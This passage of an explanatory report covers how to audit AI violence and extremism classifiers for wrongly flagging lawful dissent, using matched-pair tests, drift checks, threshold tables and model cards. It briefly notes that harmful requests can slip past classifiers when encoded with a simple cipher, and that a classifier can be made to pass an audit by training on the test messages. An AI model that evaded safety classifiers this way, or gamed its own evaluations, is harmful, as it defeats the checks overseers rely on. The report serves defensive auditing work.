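Matching the messages can reduce the number needed, because only pairs in which the classifier flags one message and not the other provide evidence of a gap. About 3,900 pairs would be enough if the classifier flagged the political version every time it flagged the ordinary one, but matching would not reduce the number if the flags within a pair were unrelated.

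The messages also have to differ from one another by more than a swapped name. An engineer who fills 78 templates with 100 place names has 7,800 messages, but the classifier may treat all the copies of a template alike, so her test may be little more precise than one with 78 messages. HateCheck has only 96 harmless templates that cover all seven groups, so it can reveal a gap of several percentage points but not one of 0.2 points.

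As a first check, the engineer can compare the classifier's scores. This requires fewer pairs of messages, since every pair provides some information even if neither message is flagged. If the political versions score 0.05 higher on average, she knows there is something to investigate. But the average doesn't measure how many people the classifier would wrongly flag, so she still needs the larger test.

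### Gaps in existing benchmarks

Most published tests of false alarms are too small or too general to show how often classifiers wrongly flag dissent. XSTest, a standard test of false refusals, has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. LR-Guard, a classifier described in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), wrongly flagged ten of them, or 4%. Its false-positive rate on another test set, WildJailbreak, was about 9%. The rate for protesters' messages could be far from either figure, because it depends so much on which harmless messages the testers choose.

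Classifiers also differ widely in how much they flag. On the harmless items in one legal test set in *Poly-Guard* (2025), the average false-positive rate was 90% for Meta's Llama Guard 2 and 63% for Llama Guard 4. The original Llama Guard flagged none of them, but that alone doesn't show it works well, since a classifier that never flags anything would get the same result. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 classifiers and reports the same split, with some blocking large amounts of safe content and others letting unsafe content through.

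*TRACE* also reports that people can hide a harmful request from many classifiers by encoding it, for example with a simple cipher. A careful attacker may therefore evade a classifier that flags an angry protester who writes plainly.

AI companies test their chatbots for political bias, and Anthropic has released its method for anyone to use. The method gives a chatbot paired requests from opposing political positions, and another model grades whether the two answers are equally good. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), two Claude models scored 95% for even-handedness, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a similar test of ChatGPT's written answers.

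These audits are useful, but they test what a chatbot writes, not how a classifier judges users. A model could write equally good speeches for two parties and still rate anger from one party's supporters as more threatening. The paired method would be fairly easy to adapt to risk classifiers, since a company could run paired messages on many of the same topics through its violence classifier and count the flags for each side.

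### Monitoring drift after release

A classifier that passes every test at launch may change within weeks. OpenAI often launches a product with strict written policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. This is sensible for a new product, but each adjustment could change how the system treats dissent.

To detect such changes, a company could collect about 8,000 examples of lawful dissent and score the same examples before every release. The examples should include chants, insults, strike calls and angry private messages, from movements that the company's staff like and ones they dislike. Engineers must keep the set out of the training data, or the classifier may learn these particular messages. They should add new slogans each year, because the set will otherwise go out of date, and report the results for those separately.

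If the number of flags rises, the company needs to know why. If the classifier reads a written policy, the company can test the old and new models with both the old and new policies to see how much each change contributed. This table shows invented results for 8,000 lawful messages.

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 8 flags | 21 flags |
| New model | 9 flags | 23 flags |

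The new policy causes nearly all of the increase, so this is drift in definition. If the new model had flagged 21 messages under the old policy, the company would have found drift in measurement. An engineer could run this comparison in an afternoon, but only if the company has kept the old model and the old policy. The record of each change should therefore include the old and new wording, the threshold, the date, the reason and who approved it.

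A change of threshold needs the same test. Before Meta lowered its threshold for hiding Palestinian comments, it could have tested harmless Arabic comments at both thresholds and counted how many more the lower one would hide.

Human reviewers need checking too, because their standards can widen as those of the volunteers judging blue dots did. Suppose reviewers confirmed 40 of 200 flagged cases as dangerous two years ago. The company removes the dates and verdicts, mixes the cases with new ones, and asks its current reviewers to judge them under the old policy. They confirm 56 of the original 200, adding 20 and dropping four. Such an uneven split would rarely happen by chance, so the reviewers' standard has probably widened.

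The choice of reviewers affects the result. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025) reports that raters' political leanings were associated with how they labelled comments supporting LGBTQ people. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) uses simulated moderation teams to show that an unrepresentative pool of moderators can leave some groups less protected from comments they find toxic. A relabelling panel should therefore include people with opposing politics, and the company should record how often they disagree.

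None of these checks shows whom the classifier misses. To find out, someone has to read messages it did not flag. At the rate of suicidal messages that OpenAI estimates, a classifier that catches 80% of them would miss 100 in every million messages sent, so a random sample of 10,000 unflagged messages would contain about one suicidal message.

Sampling more heavily just below the threshold is much more efficient. Suppose that half of the 100 missed messages are among the 10,000 unflagged ones with the highest scores. One in 200 of those is a miss, so a sample of 2,000 of them would contain about ten. The engineer must also sample some low-scoring messages and adjust for how likely she was to read each miss she finds, as in the correction for police patrols.

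Sampling unflagged messages does not work for finding planned attacks that a classifier missed, because they are too rare. In the earlier example, the classifier missed 12 planners among about 1.2 billion users. A company can instead add realistic invented threats to the messages being classified and study real attackers it failed to flag. Sampling also exposes the private conversations of people who have given no reason for suspicion. A company might therefore sample only users who agree to take part, although they may not be typical.

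### Trading wrongful flags for missed threats

The invented figures below show what different thresholds would do among a million users, 100 of whom are planning violence.

| Threshold | Planners caught | Planners missed | Harmless users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95 | 5 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.70 | 85 | 15 | 2,000 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 65 | 35 | 200 | 25% |
| 0.98 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 71% |

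Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 spares 8,000 harmless users and misses ten more planners, a ratio of 800 users spared for each extra miss. The ratio falls to 90 between 0.70 and 0.90, and to 12 between 0.90 and 0.98.

Suppose for simplicity that every flag leads straight to a police visit and that every visit to a planner prevents an attack. Someone who thinks a missed attack is 99 times as bad as a needless visit should choose a threshold of 0.70, because raising it to 0.90 spares fewer than 99 people a needless visit for each additional planner missed. Someone who thinks a missed attack is nine times as bad should choose 0.98. The second person would accept 35 more missed planners than the first. That is a very large harm, and anyone who proposes a high threshold should state it.

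A company could set a different threshold for each action. It could show a helpline banner at 0.50, although 10,000 harmless users would see it unnecessarily. It could send cases above 0.70 to a reviewer and call the police only if the reviewer finds separate evidence of a plan. Reviewers would then read 2,085 cases per million users. Harmless users whose cases were read would lose some privacy, but the police would not visit them.

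Raising the threshold also does not necessarily make the classifier fairer. If political messages made up 400 of the 2,000 false positives at a threshold of 0.70 and 80 of the 200 at 0.90, far fewer political messages would be wrongly flagged, but their share of the false positives would double from 20% to 40%. Engineers should therefore repeat the matched-pair test at every threshold the company uses.

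Correcting the classifier's scores, where possible, is better than setting a higher threshold for political messages alone. A higher threshold could bring the false-positive rate for political messages in line with the rate for other messages, but, like an exemption for political speech, it could also let attackers benefit from adding a political slogan.

### Scoring acts instead of beliefs

One correction is to change what the classifier looks for. Instead of producing a single score for "extremism" or "danger", it could check separately whether the writer intends to do something, whether it would hurt anyone, whether he has the means, and whether he has named a person or place. It would not check what he believes. An attacker may be vague about his plans, so the classifier should not require all four. Each one it found would raise the score, and a reviewer could see which ones had raised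 it.

Even with this design, the model can infer a user's politics from almost any angry message. Those politics could influence its answer to a question about intent, so engineers would have to test each question with matched pairs.

Better instructions may not be enough. Wang and Song repeated their test with HateCheck's own definition of hate speech in the prompt. Hy4's excess misses for women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. Its excess misses for immigrants, whom the definition does not list, rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4's answers sometimes included the explanation that immigrants were not on the list.

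In this case, the model followed the definition's exclusions more readily than its inclusions. If other models behave similarly, an exclusion clause for dissent might work well, but it might also make a classifier overlook threats from protesters. One model's behaviour towards one group is weak evidence, but it is a good reason to test any clause with threatening pairs as well as harmless ones.

Companies can also use matched examples to train a classifier. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes adding 69,000 artificial sentences to the training data of an earlier moderation model. Engineers filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a group of people or an object, so that the model would learn from the whole sentence and not just the name of the group. This reduced bias "to some degree" and improved the model's detection of hate.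 A company could fill similar templates with ministries and letting agencies, as long as it kept the test pairs out of the training data.

### Letting the classifier abstain

A classifier should be able to return "not enough information" when, for example, a man says the police have been parked outside his flat since the march. The company could then look at the earlier conversation, have the chatbot ask him a question, or do nothing. This option would not protect him if the company treated every such result as a flag.

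A model's stated confidence may be a poor guide to when it should abstain. Of the four models Wang and Song tested, GLM and DeepSeek were usually less confident when they were wrong. But MiniMax M3.1 Flash reported at least 90% confidence in 84% of its errors, so a rule that sent only its low-confidence cases to a reviewer would have missed most of them. MiniMax also wrongly flagged 27 of 173 statements that quoted hate speech to challenge it, sometimes while noting that they were quotations. Before engineers rely on a model's confidence, they need to measure whether it predicts the model's errors on political messages.

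### Tying access to a purpose

An accurate suicide-risk classifier can still help a manager track a strike if he can search its results. Engineers can make that harder by limiting what the system lets people do. The clinical team's password would open only self-harm flags. The system would have no free-text search, so nobody could look up "strike", and a second person from another department would have to approve any term added to its watch list. Each time someone opened a case, the system would record who opened it, under which rule, and what they did next.

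These controls would probably have changed what happened with Social Sentinel, because a police analyst who wanted to follow protesters would have had to ask someone else and leave a record. They would also slow searches in emergencies like the Arizona stadium case, so a system could allow an urgent search immediately and require a second person to review it the next day.

Logs work only if someone outside the team reads them. An authorised employee can also lie about his purpose or photograph the screen. The best technical limit is to avoid collecting data the system does not need, such as a list of which users attended a march.

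### Publishing what a classifier gets wrong

Developers often publish a model card, which describes how a model works, how well it performs and where it fails. OpenAI's *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* (2026), published on 16 November, covers a classifier that finds images of child sexual abuse. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls it the first model card for a classifier of this kind. ROOST, which provides free safety tools, worked with OpenAI on the launch.

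Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects the new classifier to flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. A flagged image would therefore be about twice as likely to show abuse. A better classifier can reduce wrongful flags without missing more cases, while only raising the threshold reduces wrongful flags at the expense of missing more cases.

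The card's most valuable figures show a weakness in the classifier. It detected about 61% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, but 85–90% of those for other racial groups, as Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. An overall detection rate would have hidden this difference. Nobody can tell whether competing tools do better, because their developers publish no cards. ROOST adds that the card explains why precision in a test can differ greatly from precision on real traffic, which any company needs to know before it sets a threshold.

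For violence, the nearest equivalent appears to be OpenAI's June 2026 document about its free moderation model. It is much less informative.

| | Child abuse image card | Moderation document |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Yes | Yes, in a sentence or two per category |
| Errors | Detailed trade-offs between precision and recall | One summary score per category |
| Results by group | Age, race and sex | None |
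| Test data | Past cases and user-uploaded images | Public data sets from 2024 or earlier |

The moderation document has no category for extremism and gives no false-positive rates. It reports a score that combines precision and recall across all thresholds, with 1 being perfect. The model scores 0.875 for violence, which includes any depiction of injury, but only 0.637 for threatening harassment, its lowest score. A classifier most needs to distinguish an angry citizen from a dangerous one when it assesses threats. The model is also meant for outside developers and may not be the system that flags ChatGPT users for possible referral to the police.

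It is unclear whether any company has published a full card for an extremism classifier. A useful one would state how many messages the company tested and give the false-positive rate for harmless political messages, broken down by target and cause, at each threshold and for each action. Experts can usually agree on whether a picture shows abuse, but no one can be sure what the writer of an angry message intends, so this card would be harder to produce than the one for images.

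### How the tests can fail

Companies increasingly use one language model to grade another, since people are too slow and expensive to label tens of thousands of messages. But the models may share a bias. Wang and Song found 26 statements that all four of their models got wrong, when about three would be expected if the models' errors were independent. Most of the 26 were abuse of an individual, such as "She should be killed", which HateCheck does not count as hate speech because it doesn't attack a protected group. A company that used three of the models to check the fourth would have missed all 26 errors.

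Results can also depend on which model does the grading. When Anthropic had GPT-5 re-grade 250 prompts from its political bias test, GPT-5 and the original grader disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed although one of them had not really done what the user asked. People should therefore label at least part of any test of dissent, and every case where the grading models disagree.

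A company can also game a published test by training its classifier on the test messages, so that it passes without treating new protesters any better. An outside auditor can prevent this by publishing her method and some old examples but writing new pairs for each audit. She also needs to test the system the company actually uses, with its current policy and thresholds, because the company could send her a milder version.

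These safeguards work only if the operator wants them to. With an open model such as gpt-oss-safeguard, a government can write a policy that defines dissent as a threat, and the matched-pair test will only help it confirm that the classifier finds dissidents. The government can also delete a technical limit as easily as an engineer added it, as the consultant in Mali did with the warrant check.
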